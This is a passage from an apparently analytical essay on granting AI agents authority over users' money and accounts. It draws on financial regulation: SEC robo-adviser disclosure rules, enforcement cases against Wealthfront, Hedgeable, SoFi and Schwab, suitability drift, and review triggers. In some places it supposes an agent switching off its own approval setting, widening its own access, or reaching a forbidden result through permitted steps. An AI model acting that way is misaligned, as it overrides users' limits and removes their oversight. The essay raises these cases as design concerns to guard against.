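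Changes that widen an agent's own access need a stricter rule. The user should have to make each one personally, using controls the agent can't operate. If an agent could switch off the setting that makes it ask for approval, or connect itself to another bank account, it could remove every other limit in the grant. Including this power in the original grant wouldn't solve the problem, because the user would be agreeing to permissions that nobody had yet described.

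The power of attorney list already includes appointing other agents, and FINRA's "stated individual" requirement has a similar effect. Applying the rule literally to software would be unworkable, though, because an AI agent may split one task among many copies of itself. If the provider is responsible for all the copies, they are more like a firm's staff than new appointees. But handing work to another company's agent should require an express grant, because the user never chose that company and may have no contract with it. The second agent should get no more power than the task requires.

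### What a list misses

Any such list will be incomplete. A list that covers gifts and loans might leave out canceling the user's health insurance, deleting the only copy of a file or publishing a private letter. An agent can also reach a forbidden result by permitted steps. If it may sell the user's property but not give it away, it could still sell a $900 bicycle for $5, which is nearly a gift. A longer list helps only up to a point, because a user faced with fifty boxes is likely to tick them all.

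A separate account with a fixed amount of money answers part of this objection, because it limits the loss without requiring anyone to predict how it will happen. Suppose the user in the travel example had given the agent a prepaid card that receives $300 a month and does not carry over unspent money. Six round trips cost $240, so the agent could have booked them all. It could not have bought the annual pass without asking the user, and nobody would have needed to decide what "keep my travel costs down" meant. The user might miss a good deal while the agent waits for an answer, but that is a small drawback compared with the dispute it avoids. Robinhood's agentic accounts work on the same principle.

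The limit depends on the rules for refilling the account. If the card refills automatically from the user's bank account when it runs low, or if the agent can request a top-up that goes through automatically, the real limit is the bank balance. Borrowing also weakens the limit, because an account that allows it can lose more than the user put in.

A spending limit also doesn't cap the user's liability. The agent's contracts generally count as the user's own, so an agent with $20 on its card could still sign a year's lease and leave the user owing the rent. The limit protects the user fully only if the other party has agreed to collect no more than the card's balance, or if the agent can't make commitments on credit.

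A general-purpose agent can do a lot of damage that a limit on its account balance would not prevent. An agent that handles mail, for example, can reveal a secret without spending anything. A separate mailbox would keep it away from old correspondence, but it could still end a friendship or accept a job with one message. The list of named powers therefore matters more for these agents, and it would have to include acts that brokerage rules have not needed to cover, such as resigning from a job or sending medical records.

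## What users must be told, and whether disclosure works

A user who ticks a box marked "may make purchases" has given the agent permission to buy things, but may not know how it will choose them or who earns money from the choice. American investment advisers must tell clients about such things before they can rely on consent. The SEC has explained how this requirement applies to automated advisers and has penalized several of them for failing to comply.

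### The test of informed consent

Under the SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019), human advisers and robo-advisers must eliminate every conflict of interest that might bias their advice, even unconsciously, or disclose it fully and fairly enough for the client to give informed consent. They must also disclose other material facts about the relationship, such as how often they will check the portfolio.

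Disclosure has to be specific enough for the client to understand the conflict and decide whether to accept it. An adviser can't just say that it has "conflicts", or that it has "other clients" without explaining how it will handle clashes between them. The SEC allows an adviser to say that it "may" have a conflict that doesn't exist yet but could reasonably arise. The adviser can't use "may" alone for a conflict that already exists, or put it in front of a list of every conceivable conflict so that the real ones are hard to find.

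Some firms objected that the word "informed" made the test depend on what each client actually understood. The SEC replied that an adviser has to design the disclosure so that a client is able to understand it, but doesn't have to establish that a particular client did. Consent doesn't have to be in writing, and a client can give it by signing up, or by staying after the disclosure. But an adviser can't rely on consent if it knew, or should have known, that the client didn't understand the conflict. For this the SEC cites its 1948 decision against Arleen Hughes, an adviser whose clients had signed an agreement that left out essential facts and that some of them did not understand.

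Some conflicts of interest are too complicated to explain to an ordinary client, so the adviser has to remove them or reduce them until they can be explained. Even valid consent to a conflict doesn't excuse bad advice, since the adviser must still act in the client's best interest.

The SEC also regards a blanket waiver of all conflicts as inconsistent with the law, however sophisticated the client. Its reason, quoted from the *Restatement of Agency*, is that people who sign a broad release can't foresee how the agent might exploit it, while people who consent to a specific transaction or type of conduct have "a focused opportunity" to assess the risks. A user who agrees that an AI agent "may take any action that helps you" hasn't had that opportunity.

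### The 2017 guidance for robo-advisers

In February 2017 the SEC (2017) published staff guidance on how robo-advisers could meet their duties. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017) reprints it. The staff offered suggestions and accepted that some would not apply to every firm. Their starting point was that a robo-adviser's client may never speak to a person, so the text on the screen may be the client's only source of information.

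The staff suggested that a firm tell clients that an algorithm manages their accounts and describe what it does, such as choosing and rebalancing a portfolio. The firm should also explain the algorithm's assumptions and limits. If the algorithm relies on modern portfolio theory, a standard method of spreading money across investments to balance risk against return, the firm should explain that theory's assumptions and limits too. It should also warn clients about the risks of automation. For example, the algorithm might rebalance regardless of market conditions or more often than the client expects, and it might not cope with a prolonged change in the market.

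Another suggestion was to describe when the firm might override the algorithm, for example by halting trading when markets are under stress. Some clients will care about this more than about portfolio theory, because a halt during a crash stops them from both buying and selling.

A firm should explain any role that another company has in developing, managing or owning the algorithm, and any conflict of interest this creates. In the staff's example, a developer offers the algorithm at a discount, and the algorithm then directs clients into products that earn the developer a fee. The firm should disclose indirect costs as well as its own fees. It should also tell clients how much humans are involved, since employees may oversee the algorithm without monitoring each account. Finally, it should explain how it uses clients' information, including whether it bases its advice only on their questionnaire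 answers, and how and when clients should update those answers.

The staff also warned against creating false impressions. A firm that ignores a client's taxes and debts shouldn't imply that it is providing a comprehensive financial plan. A firm also shouldn't suggest that its algorithm considers a client's other accounts with the firm if the algorithm doesn't.

The staff suggested that firms show key disclosures before sign-up, emphasize them with design features such as pop-up boxes, and adapt them for phones. Firms could offer more detail, for clients who want it, through a page of frequently asked questions or through tooltips, which are short explanations that appear when the user points at a term. The staff also suggested that firms consider a procedure for telling clients when a change to the code may materially affect their portfolios.

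### False statements about software and results

The SEC brought its first two cases against robo-advisers in December 2018. Both firms, and the firms in the two later cases below, settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested the SEC's account.

Wealthfront, which managed over $11 billion, offered tax-loss harvesting, in which its software sold investments at a loss so that clients could set the loss against other income or gains and pay less tax. A client can lose this benefit by buying the same or a nearly identical security within 30 days, which is called a wash sale. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC* (2018), Wealthfront claimed in a paper on its website that it monitored all of a client's accounts to avoid any trade that might trigger a wash sale. The claim stayed up from October 2012 to mid-May 2016, but the software was not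 programmed to do this at any time in that period.

At least 31 percent of the accounts enrolled in the service had wash sales, though the order doesn't give the number of accounts. The effect was fairly small, since wash sales made up about 2.3 percent of the tax losses harvested from 2014 to 2016. Wealthfront paid a $250,000 penalty, which also covered other violations, including paying bloggers for client referrals without the required disclosures. It also had to send every client a copy of the order.

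Hedgeable, a much smaller firm with $81 million under management, published a misleading comparison of results from at least 2016 until April 2017. It showed Hedgeable's clients earning 4.2 percent a year over 2014 and 2015, while clients of two rivals lost 0.53 percent. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Hedgeable, Inc* (2018), the firm counted 22 client accounts for 2014 and 38 for 2015, and left out 1,104 others. It included only accounts open for a full calendar year, whose owners had probably done better than average. It estimated the rivals' returns from what it could see on their websites, and it presented two-year totals as annual rates. The penalty was $80,000.

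Reading everything these two firms published would have left a client worse informed. Wealthfront's error is more relevant to AI agents because it concerned what the software would do after the client signed up. The SEC also faulted the firm for lacking an adequate written procedure to confirm that the paper matched its practice.

### Discretion used in the firm's own interest

In the two later cases, clients had given the firm authority to choose their investments, and the firm used it in ways that also benefited itself or its affiliates.

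On April 12, 2019, SoFi Wealth sold funds in about 20,000 client accounts and put the money into two new funds that its parent company sponsored. The SEC (2021) found that the firm had not explained that it preferred its parent's funds, that it was using the investments to promote the SoFi brand, or that it planned to put a large sum into the new funds on their second day of trading. The firm also had not considered clients' taxes. The sales produced about $772,000 in short-term and $662,000 in long-term capital gains, according to InvestmentNews' *SoFi fined $300,000 by SEC over proprietary fund sales* (2021).

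Two weeks earlier, on March 29, SoFi Wealth had amended its official brochure to tell clients that their new mix of funds "may include" funds sponsored by SoFi. By then its investment committee had approved the two funds without considering other companies' funds as replacements, according to JD Supra's *SEC Sanctions Robo-Adviser*. The SEC therefore found the word "may" inadequate. SoFi began refunding clients for the taxes in September 2019, according to InvestmentNews' *SoFi refunds investors for tax hit caused by proprietary ETFs* (2019). It agreed to the $300,000 penalty well after that.

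In the largest case, Charles Schwab's robo-adviser kept part of each portfolio in cash at an affiliated bank, which lent the money out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients. From March 2015 to November 2018, Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash, and it advertised the service as having no advisory or hidden fees. Schwab's own analyses showed that under most market conditions the cash would reduce clients' returns without reducing their risk, according to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients About Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022).

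Three Schwab companies paid a $135 million penalty and $52 million in repaid profits and interest. All of the money, about $187 million, went to harmed clients. The SEC's summary does not give the number of accounts, but Charles Schwab's *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC Related to 2015-2018 Disclosures* refers to "hundreds of thousands" of people who had benefited from the service.

Charles Schwab's clients had in a sense agreed to the arrangement, since the company treats enrollment in the service as consent to moving spare cash to its bank. That consent covered where the cash would go, but it couldn't cover the cost to the client or Schwab's reason for holding so much cash, because Schwab hadn't disclosed either.

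### Whether people understand disclosures

The best-known test of investor disclosures in the United States was of Form CRS, a short summary of services, fees and conflicts that brokers and advisers give to ordinary customers. The SEC proposed a version in April 2018 and commissioned the research organization RAND to test it. According to NAPA, an association of retirement plan advisers, RAND surveyed its nationally representative online panel, and independent firms interviewed people in Denver and Pittsburgh. RAND showed survey respondents a sample form for an invented firm, split over five screens, according to PLANADVISER's *SEC Publishes Favorable CRS Form User Testing Results*. Respondents then gave their opinions of the form and rated their own understanding of it.

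InvestmentNews' *SEC tests show investors don't understand disclosure form for brokers, advisers* gives the survey's sample size as 1,816 people, while the Investment Adviser Association, a trade group, says 1,460 people completed it and 31 people gave interviews. The larger figure may include people who were invited but did not finish.

In RAND's investor testing of Form CRS, nearly 90 percent of survey respondents said the form would help them make informed decisions, and 75 percent said it helped them understand key terms and conflicts. But InvestmentNews reported that the interviews showed participants had not absorbed what they read. Jay Clayton, then the SEC chairman, said the results supported the agency's efforts. The Consumer Federation of America emphasized the gap between the survey, which recorded opinions, and the interviews. Americans for Financial Reform's *Sign On Letter re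 RAND Investor Testing of Form CRS* (2018) pointed out that many respondents had called important sections difficult to understand.

The critics have the stronger argument. A survey of opinions can't show that people understood a form, and the Investment Adviser Association's *Comments on the Investor Advocate Report Regarding Investor Testing* notes that RAND did not design the survey to measure comprehension objectively. Thirty-one interviews can reveal that a document is confusing, though they are too few to estimate what share of the public would be confused. The Consumer Federation of America's *Final Report on Testing of Proposed Customer Relationship Summary Disclosures* (2018), which describes a separate round of interviews, cites an estimate that ten participants are enough to uncover 90 percent of usability problems.

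RAND tested only one version of the draft form, so different wording might have worked better. The results also don't show whether people would act on what they read. A client could understand that a firm earns money from idle cash and still leave the account as it is.

In a laboratory study, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar that they could see only briefly. Advisers who had examined the jar more closely sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. When the experimenters disclosed the incentive for high estimates, advisers with that incentive inflated their suggestions even further. The estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough, so disclosure left them worse off. One explanation is that advisers felt freer to exaggerate once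 the estimators had fair warning.

In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would imply that they thought the adviser was dishonest. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from someone other than the adviser, when people could decide in private, or when they could change their minds later.

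These experiments were games with small stakes, and a firm that values its reputation might behave better than an anonymous adviser. People may also feel less pressure to be polite when the adviser is software. But participants could discount each piece of advice as it arrived, which a user can't do when an AI agent with standing discretion has already acted. That user can respond to the disclosure only by choosing settings, watching the agent more closely or declining the service.

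### What an AI provider could disclose

A robo-adviser can come close to disclosing its steps in advance, since its routine trades only restore a set mix of funds. The provider of a general AI agent can't do this. If a user tells the agent in January to keep travel costs down, nobody can list everything it might do by June. The provider could publish a technical account of the model, but the user still couldn't predict whether the agent would buy a $1,800 annual rail pass.

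The parts of the 2017 guidance about how an algorithm works are therefore the hardest to apply to AI agents, but those about people and money apply with little change. A provider can disclose which company supplies the model, whether shops or hotels pay for recommendations, what data the agent uses, whether anyone monitors the agent, and when the provider might suspend it. As in SoFi's case, the wording should match what the provider has already decided. A provider that has signed a commission agreement with a hotel chain shouldn't tell users that it "may" work with partners.

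A provider could disclose the agent's aims instead of its steps. "The agent looks for the lowest price for each trip" rules out the annual pass, while "The agent looks for the lowest total cost over the next year" suggests that it might buy one. Users can then anticipate such a purchase even if the provider did not foresee it. But a provider can easily describe the aims in flattering terms. Schwab told clients that its robo-adviser would seek "optimal" returns, which gave them no indication of how much cash they would hold or why. A statement of aims is more informative if it includes what the agent will sacrifice, for example that it will accept non-refundable tickets to save money.

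Limits are easier to check. If a provider promises that the agent will never spend more than $100 on anything non-refundable without asking, the user can understand that promise without understanding the model. A false limit can do more harm than none, though, because it gives people a reason to stop checking. Wealthfront's clients, for example, had little reason to look for wash sales when the firm claimed to be doing it for them. Users should therefore know whether a limit is an instruction that the model might not follow or a block that it can't get around.

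Describing the worst case shows the user what is at stake, and it can be done briefly and clearly: "The agent could lose all $1,000 in this account." For an agent that handles mail, the worst case might be sending a private message to the wrong person with no way to recall it. But a general agent has a great many worst cases, and a cautious lawyer would want to include them all. The list would then have the same fault as the long lists of possible conflicts that the SEC criticized. A provider could help by reporting how often things go wrong, such as the share of purchases that users reversed in the past three months.

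When a user first grants an agent authority, the screen should probably show the agent's limits and the worst possible outcomes most prominently, because the user can compare these with the losses they could tolerate. The agent's aims matter more as the limits become looser. A user whose agent can spend only $20 a week has little need to know how it weighs price against comfort.

### Disclosure as consent and as a promise

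Under the SEC's test, a client can validly consent to a conflict without reading the disclosure, as long as it was clear enough and the client stayed with the firm. A firm with millions of clients needs some rule like this because it can't check what each one understood. But such consent is weak evidence of what a client wanted, and the Form CRS interviews suggest that many people would misunderstand a disclosure even after reading it.

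Better wording might have achieved little in SoFi's case. Even if the firm had told its 20,000 clients on March 29 that it would move their money into its parent's funds on April 12, that SoFi would benefit and that they might owe tax, most might never have opened the message. Their silence could still have counted as consent to the conflict of interest, though the firm would have remained responsible for ignoring their taxes.

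AI agents make the problem worse, because a disclosure can't describe an action that nobody has foreseen. Disclosure can support consent to a type of action it describes, such as buying non-refundable tickets for under $100, but a general warning that the agent might do unexpected things can't extend that consent to other types of action.

Disclosure can also help when users don't read it, because a regulator can compare what a firm wrote about its conduct with what it did. The SEC based its finding against Wealthfront on a comparison of the firm's paper with its software, without evidence that any particular client had relied on the paper. The SEC didn't have to prove intent, because negligence is enough under the provision it used. A firm may also drop a conflict rather than disclose it, for fear that clients will refuse or go elsewhere. The SEC predicted this effect in 2019 but said its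 size was hard to assess.

This discipline is slow, as the four orders came between 20 months and more than three and a half years after the conduct ended. It also depends heavily on the regulator. Six days before the Schwab order, a federal judge dismissed clients' class action over the same cash holdings, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Slams Schwab for $186M Over Misleading 'No Hidden Fee' Ads, Filings* (2022).

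The SoFi and Schwab cases also depended on a duty to disclose. They were largely about what the firms had left out, and an adviser has to disclose its conflicts of interest whether or not the client asks. Most providers of shopping or email agents have no comparable duty. General consumer law prohibits them from deceiving people, but a provider can lower its risk of breaking that law by promising very little. If the law punishes only false statements, providers are safest being vague, and users learn less.

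Disclosure would therefore discipline AI providers only if the law specified what they must state, starting with the agent's limits and any payments from sellers, and if someone checked those statements against the agent's behavior. Wealthfront failed to make that check for its own paper. AI agents could be checked by testing. A provider that promises a $100 limit on non-refundable purchases could run the agent through thousands of simulated bookings before publishing the promise, repeat the test after each change of model, and keep the results for a regulator to inspect.

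## How a mandate stops fitting the user

A user can fully understand a mandate when they agree to it and later find that it no longer suits them. In finance, suitability is the fit between what a firm does for a client and the client's finances, goals and tolerance for risk. Suitability drift is the loss of that fit because the client, the portfolio or the agent has changed since the client consented.

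### From answers to trades

A robo-adviser turns a client's questionnaire answers into a risk score, which determines the client's model portfolio. Suppose a 50-year-old client with $100,000 answers five questions worth up to 10 points each and scores 27. The firm treats 21 to 30 points as a moderate appetite for risk and assigns moderate clients a model portfolio of 60 percent shares and 40 percent bonds. From then on, the software keeps the account close to 60/40 without asking the client again.

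Under the American test, as restated in the SEC staff's 2017 guidance (reprinted by Morgan Lewis), an adviser must reasonably determine that its advice suits the client's financial situation and investment objectives. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, adds the client's knowledge and experience. Under ESMA's *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023), the financial situation includes the client's ability to bear losses, and the objectives include their risk tolerance. These can conflict when a client is comfortable with risk but needs the money for next month's rent.

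ESMA accepts that a client who hands over a portfolio may know less about each investment than one who takes advice and makes the final decision. In return, it expects the firm to understand the client very clearly. It also lets the firm judge later investment decisions against the strategy in the client's agreement, if the agreement sets out a suitable strategy in enough detail. A trade that brings the account back to 60/40 then passes because the agreement calls for that split. This is practical for software that trades thousands of accounts, but a wrong or outdated answer from the client can affect every trade without making any single trade look wrong.

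### What regulators found wrong with questionnaires

The SEC staff found that some questionnaires gave clients no room to add information or explain an answer. Some robo-advisers also had no way for employees to ask follow-up questions, sort out inconsistencies or help a client who was stuck.

In 2018, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found bigger gaps in the information that automated investment firms collected from clients. Its *Automated investment services* describes reviews of seven firms that managed portfolios online at their own discretion (over half the firms in that market) and three that gave one-off automated advice. Some of the discretionary firms never asked about clients' knowledge and experience, because they thought their service suited everyone. Some of the advice services did not collect enough information about clients' debts and other outgoings.

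A missing question about debt can matter more than all the others. If the client with $100,000 also owes $30,000 on credit cards at 20 percent, the debt costs $6,000 a year, far more than $30,000 in a moderate portfolio is likely to earn. The best advice is probably to pay off the cards, but a questionnaire that omits debt can't lead to that advice. The FCA did not report how many firms had each fault, and it said that many had since significantly changed their processes.

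A scoring system can also hide contradictions between a client's answers. Suppose a client gives the most cautious answer about losses, worth 0 points, but wants to double the money in five years, worth 10. Doubling in five years takes a return of about 15 percent a year, which nobody can earn without a serious risk of loss. The client scores 10 points, the same as a client who gives two middling answers worth 5 each. Both could end up with the same portfolio, although no portfolio can give the first client what they asked for.

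ESMA tells firms to consider a client's answers as a whole and contact the client about any material contradiction, such as a cautious risk profile combined with ambitious objectives. The SEC staff suggested that the software alert the client on screen or flag the answers for the firm to follow up. An on-screen alert is cheaper, but the client can clear it by changing whichever answer rules out the portfolio they want. ESMA also warns about this risk, because a firm might encourage clients to give answers that open up riskier products.

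Clients can also misjudge themselves. ESMA advises firms to ask how large a loss a client would accept over a given period, instead of asking whether they feel comfortable with risk. A firm can use a multiple-choice test to check whether a client understands a product. ESMA thinks clients may be more likely to overestimate their knowledge when they deal only with software.

The Massachusetts Securities Division had broader doubts. In an April 2016 policy statement, also in the Morgan Lewis collection, it said that fully automated robo-advisers, as typically structured, "may be inherently unable" to act as fiduciaries. It objected that they relied on brief questionnaires, ignored assets that clients held elsewhere and did not verify what clients told them. They also left clients to decide whether the service was right for them, and might not detect that a client was a child or had diminished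 mental capacity.

"Inherently" is too strong for most of these objections, because software can ask about outside assets and check some answers against bank records. The division itself noted that nothing in the law guarantees that human contact will satisfy an adviser's duties. The point about mental capacity is harder to answer, since a person on the phone may notice confusion that a web form would not detect. The statement did not apply to SEC-registered advisers, which included most of the popular robo-advisers.

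A longer questionnaire could also produce a worse profile, because people who resent a question may answer it carelessly. When ESMA (2026) gathered views on how ordinary people invest, consumer associations reported that clients often did not understand why firms needed so much personal detail. Some clients found questions about income and assets intrusive.

### Three sources of drift

Even accurate answers describe the client only as they were on the day they answered. After that, the client's life can change, market movements can change the portfolio, and the firm can change the agent or its method.

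When a client's life changes, the same portfolio may no longer suit them. ESMA's examples of relevant facts include marriage, a new child, a child starting university, job security, approaching retirement and plans to buy property. Any of these could make a 60/40 portfolio too risky or too cautious.

Market movements also change the portfolio while the client's needs stay the same. The client in the example starts with $60,000 in shares and $40,000 in bonds. Suppose shares return 8 percent a year, bonds return 2 percent, and nobody trades for ten years. The shares grow to $60,000 × 1.08¹⁰, or about $129,500, and the bonds grow to $40,000 × 1.02¹⁰, or about $48,800. The account is now worth about $178,300, and shares make up roughly 73 percent of it, up from 60 percent, although the client has made no new decision.

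The client is now richer but also more exposed to a fall in share prices. If share prices halved, the account would lose about $64,800, compared with about $53,500 for a 60/40 account of the same size. At 60, the client bears more risk than they agreed to at 50 and has fewer working years left to make up a loss.

Rebalancing to the original mix corrects this kind of drift. At the end of the ten years, the software would sell about $22,600 of shares and buy bonds with the proceeds. It could also act sooner, for example whenever shares pass 65 percent of the account, which would first happen in the fourth year. Rebalancing keeps the account at the level of risk the client chose, but it lowers returns when shares keep rising. If the software restored the 60/40 mix every year, the account would earn 5.6 percent a year and reach about $172,400, which is $5,900 less than without rebalancing, even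 before taxes and trading costs.

But rebalancing only restores the mix the client originally chose, so it can't help when the client's life has changed. Suppose the client loses their job after three years and expects to need $60,000 from the account over the next two. With yearly rebalancing, the account holds about $117,800, including $47,100 in bonds. Then share prices fall by 30 percent. To get back to 60/40, as the mandate requires, the software sells about $8,500 of bonds and buys shares, just when the client needs safe money to live on.

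Rebalancing doesn't correct a change in the firm's method either, and can even apply that change to clients' accounts. If the firm decides that moderate clients should hold 70 percent in shares, the next automatic trades move every moderate account to 70/30. The firm can also keep the mix but change the funds in it, as SoFi Wealth did when it moved clients into its parent company's funds.

Regulators expect firms to control such changes. ESMA asks them to document an algorithm's purpose and design, test it, keep records of changes, and have procedures for dealing with errors, which may include suspending advice. The SEC staff suggested that firms test code before they start using it and periodically afterward, and check that modifications would not harm client accounts. New code that does what its designers intended can pass these tests even if 70/30 doesn't suit a person who agreed to 60/40.

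### The duty to monitor

An American investment adviser has to watch for drift throughout the relationship. In its 2019 interpretation, the SEC described a duty to provide advice and monitoring as often as the client's best interest requires, given what the two have agreed. The duty is relatively extensive when an adviser manages money continuously for a regular fee based on account size. An adviser who sells a single financial plan for a one-time fee is unlikely to have a duty to monitor. The adviser and client can agree on a schedule, such as quarterly or monthly monitoring, if the client gives informed consent.

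In an ongoing relationship, the adviser must monitor the investments and also consider whether the type of account still serves the client. To keep a reasonable understanding of an ordinary client's objectives, it will generally need to update its information about the client. How often depends on the circumstances, including whether the adviser knows of events that could make the old information wrong. The SEC gives retirement, a change in marital status and a change in tax law as examples. Its first draft said that an adviser "must" update the information, but the final version makes the duty depend on what is reasonable.

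Brokers follow a different rule, Regulation Best Interest, which the SEC adopted in 2019. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation Best Interest (Reg BI)* quotes the rule's requirement that a broker act in an ordinary customer's best interest "at the time the recommendation is made". The rule generally creates no continuing obligation. According to the National Law Review's *SEC adopts new broker dealer rule also affecting investment advisers*, a broker's silence about an investment counts as a recommendation to keep it only if the broker has agreed to monitor the account.

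Suppose a broker recommends a 60/40 fund in January to a customer who retires in June. If the recommendation was sound in January, Regulation Best Interest does not require the broker to go back to it in June. An adviser who manages the same customer's money and learns of the retirement may have to make new inquiries. The adviser's duty continues even when nobody trades. (The contrast is sharpest when the broker has no discretion over the account.)

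The adviser's duty works less well when the firm rarely hears from the client. Learning that a client has retired can trigger a new inquiry, but a robo-adviser that never asks may never find out. The Massachusetts regulator found that the contracts robo-advisers used in 2016 often disclaimed any duty to keep asking about clients' circumstances and left clients to report changes. The firms also frequently declined to carry out periodic reviews. Traditional advisers sometimes require clients to report changes too, and the regulator did not consider this a breach in itself. But a traditional adviser may also learn about a change, such as a divorce, in casual conversation with the client.

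### What clients do after delegating

Out-of-date information seems to be common. Most of the discretionary firms in the FCA's 2018 sample could not show that they had adequate and up-to-date information about their clients. Firms told ESMA that they had difficulty getting updated information from clients and that current practice required updates "too frequently". Many would prefer to refresh a profile only when they notice a significant change or the client asks, and otherwise have the client confirm periodically that nothing has changed. That would save everyone time, but a firm that deals with its clients through an app has few chances to notice a change, and clients can click "no change" without thinking.

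Frequent updates to a client's profile may not keep it accurate. ESMA suggests that firms look for profiles that change too often, or in the days just before a recommended investment. In these cases, the client's circumstances may not have changed, and someone may have edited the answers to make an unsuitable product look suitable.

There is less evidence on how often clients look at their accounts or override the software. Firms told ESMA that only 1 to 10 percent of online clients open the key information document, a short summary of a product's costs and risks. This suggests that few clients want to read such documents, but those who skip them may still check their balance every day. SEC staff observed that many robo-advisers let clients pick a portfolio other than the recommended one, sometimes with no chance to discuss it with an adviser. The FCA saw clients disregard automated advice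 without receiving any warning. Neither regulator said how often clients went against the recommendation.

There is better evidence on what happens to portfolios. D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, studied investors who adopted an automated adviser. Those who had held too few stocks became more diversified and earned better returns relative to the market. Investors who were already well diversified traded more afterward but did no better. However, returns and diversification don't measure whether a portfolio still matched its owner's needs. A well-diversified portfolio can be wrong for someone who needs the money next year.

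### Stored instructions, memory and new models

All three sources of drift affect AI agents. A user's life can change while an old instruction stays in force, as when the user in the travel example stops visiting the client but the agent keeps looking for cheap trains. Most agents have nothing like the questionnaire to update, because the user never described their circumstances in one place. The facts may be scattered across a January instruction, a few chats and an inbox.

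Many small actions can add up to the equivalent of market drift. Suppose a customer with $5,000 in an account tells an agent to buy $100 of a stock after every 2 percent fall, and the stock has 30 such days in a year. Each purchase follows the instruction exactly, but together they put $3,000 into one company. Similarly, an agent that manages mail might add one sensible filter a week, and after a year 52 filters determine which messages the user sees.

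Rebalancing works for a 60/40 portfolio because the target is a number. An agent can follow a similar rule if the user sets a numerical limit, such as no more than 20 percent of the account in one stock or $300 a month on travel. Users don't have a target mix for an inbox, so this kind of drift, the only one finance can correct automatically, is much harder to correct for a general-purpose agent.

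Changes to the agent may matter more than they do in finance. Given the instruction "keep my travel costs down", one model might choose the cheapest ticket for each trip, while its replacement might buy an $1,800 annual pass, even though the user's instruction and circumstances are the same. ESMA can ask a robo-advice firm to write down its decision rules, but a language model has no such list of rules for weighing a saving against a risk.

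Before replacing a model, a provider could instead run the new one on a user's stored instructions and last 100 decisions, without carrying anything out, and show the user where the two models' choices differ. This would catch the annual pass if the opportunity to buy one had come up before. It would reveal little about how the new model would act in new situations, and the provider would have to keep and process a lot of private information.

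Many agents also keep a memory, a store of notes from earlier conversations and tasks. Memory can reduce drift, because a user who mentions a new baby while asking for a restaurant has told the agent something that a robo-adviser might not learn for years. But a note can remain in memory after the reason for it has gone. "Prefers the 7 a.m. train" may date from a month when the user had early meetings, and an agent that reads only the note will keep booking that train. The note would be more useful if it recorded the date, what the user said, and whether the agent had inferred the rest.

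### Inferring what the user wants now

An agent could also infer current preferences from the user's behavior instead of asking. The case for this is strong when people don't update their details. If salary payments stop or the user hasn't visited the client for six weeks, the old instruction probably needs review. Under agency law, human agents are already expected to draw such conclusions.

Some behavior is poor evidence, though, because the agent helped to produce it. If an agent always books budget hotels, the user may stay in them only to avoid arguing about each booking. An agent that learns from records of these stays will become more confident in its own first guess.

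In the 60/40 account, inference could hide the drift completely. After ten years without rebalancing, the client holds 73 percent in shares and has never complained. An agent that infers risk tolerance from holdings could conclude that the client is comfortable with 73 percent and raise the target to match. The record would then show no gap between the mandate and the portfolio, but the client would still bear the extra risk. A fixed target of 60 percent would have kept the gap visible. Inferring tolerance from trades has a similar flaw, because a client who buys eagerly in a rising market may discover a lower tolerance in the next crash.

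ESMA's rules on questionnaires that firms fill in for clients offer a partial solution. A firm that uses a client's past transactions to answer questions about knowledge and experience must use only objective, relevant and reliable information. The client must be able to review and correct each answer, and the firm should not predict experience from assumptions. For an AI agent, these rules would allow the statement "you have traded options four times since March", but would allow "you seem comfortable with options" only if the user confirmed it.

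Inferring what a user now wants reduces drift when it leads the agent to question an old instruction, but tends to hide drift when the agent silently replaces the instruction. An agent that wrongly infers that a user wants less risk might miss a good purchase, which is usually less harmful than spending money the user needs. It would therefore be reasonable to let an agent hold back based on an inference but require the user's confirmation before it takes more risk or spends more. Holding back should mean pausing new actions, because selling a portfolio or canceling a year's bookings on a mistaken guess could do as much damage as the drift.

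## Events and dates that require fresh consent

Drift does less harm if the firm or agent regularly checks back with the user. A re-consent trigger is a date or event after which the firm or agent must get the user's consent again before continuing. Many financial rules resemble re-consent triggers, but most just require the firm to tell the client about an event or ask whether the client's circumstances have changed. Only a few end the firm's authority unless the client agrees again. The quickest way to tell these rules apart is to check what happens if the client never replies.

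### Reviews on fixed dates

An American firm that manages thousands of small accounts in much the same way can look like a mutual fund, which must register with the SEC and follow much stricter rules. The SEC's *Status of Investment Advisory Programs Under the Investment Company Act of 1940* (1997) created Rule 3a-4, a safe harbor for firms with discretion over such accounts. Robo-advisers fit this description closely.

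To qualify, the firm must manage each account according to that client's finances and goals. eCFR's *Status of investment advisory programs*, current to June 2026, requires the firm to contact each client at least once a year to ask whether these have changed and whether the client wants any restrictions, such as a ban on a particular stock. At least once a quarter, the firm must also remind the client in writing to report changes, and provide a way to do so.

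A client who ignored every message for five years would receive at least 20 reminders and five annual contacts, and the rule would still allow the firm to keep trading. The contacts update the firm's information about its clients and help show that it treats them as individuals, but they don't renew consent. The rule is also optional, since a firm that skips the reminders and contacts does not automatically count as a fund.

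*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2016) fills in the details of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services. It requires a firm that provides periodic suitability assessments to review its earlier recommendations at least once a year. The client may have to supply new facts for the review but does not have to consent to the service again.

The UK kept this yearly minimum after leaving the EU, according to DWF's *FCA concludes its advice guidance boundary review*. In March 2026 the FCA proposed letting firms decide how often to review, based on the client's needs and attitude to risk and the complexity of the investments. It thought this could lower costs and free advisers to serve more people, according to the National Law Review's *FCA Changes to Ongoing Advice Rules* (2026). The FCA's *Simplifying the pensions and investment advice rules* (2026), published on December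 2, contains final rules that allow tiered ongoing services for customers with different needs. The rules apply from June 2, 2027, according to Wraight's *FCA finalises rules letting firms give narrower advice on single money decisions* (2026), so the yearly minimum stays in force at least until then.

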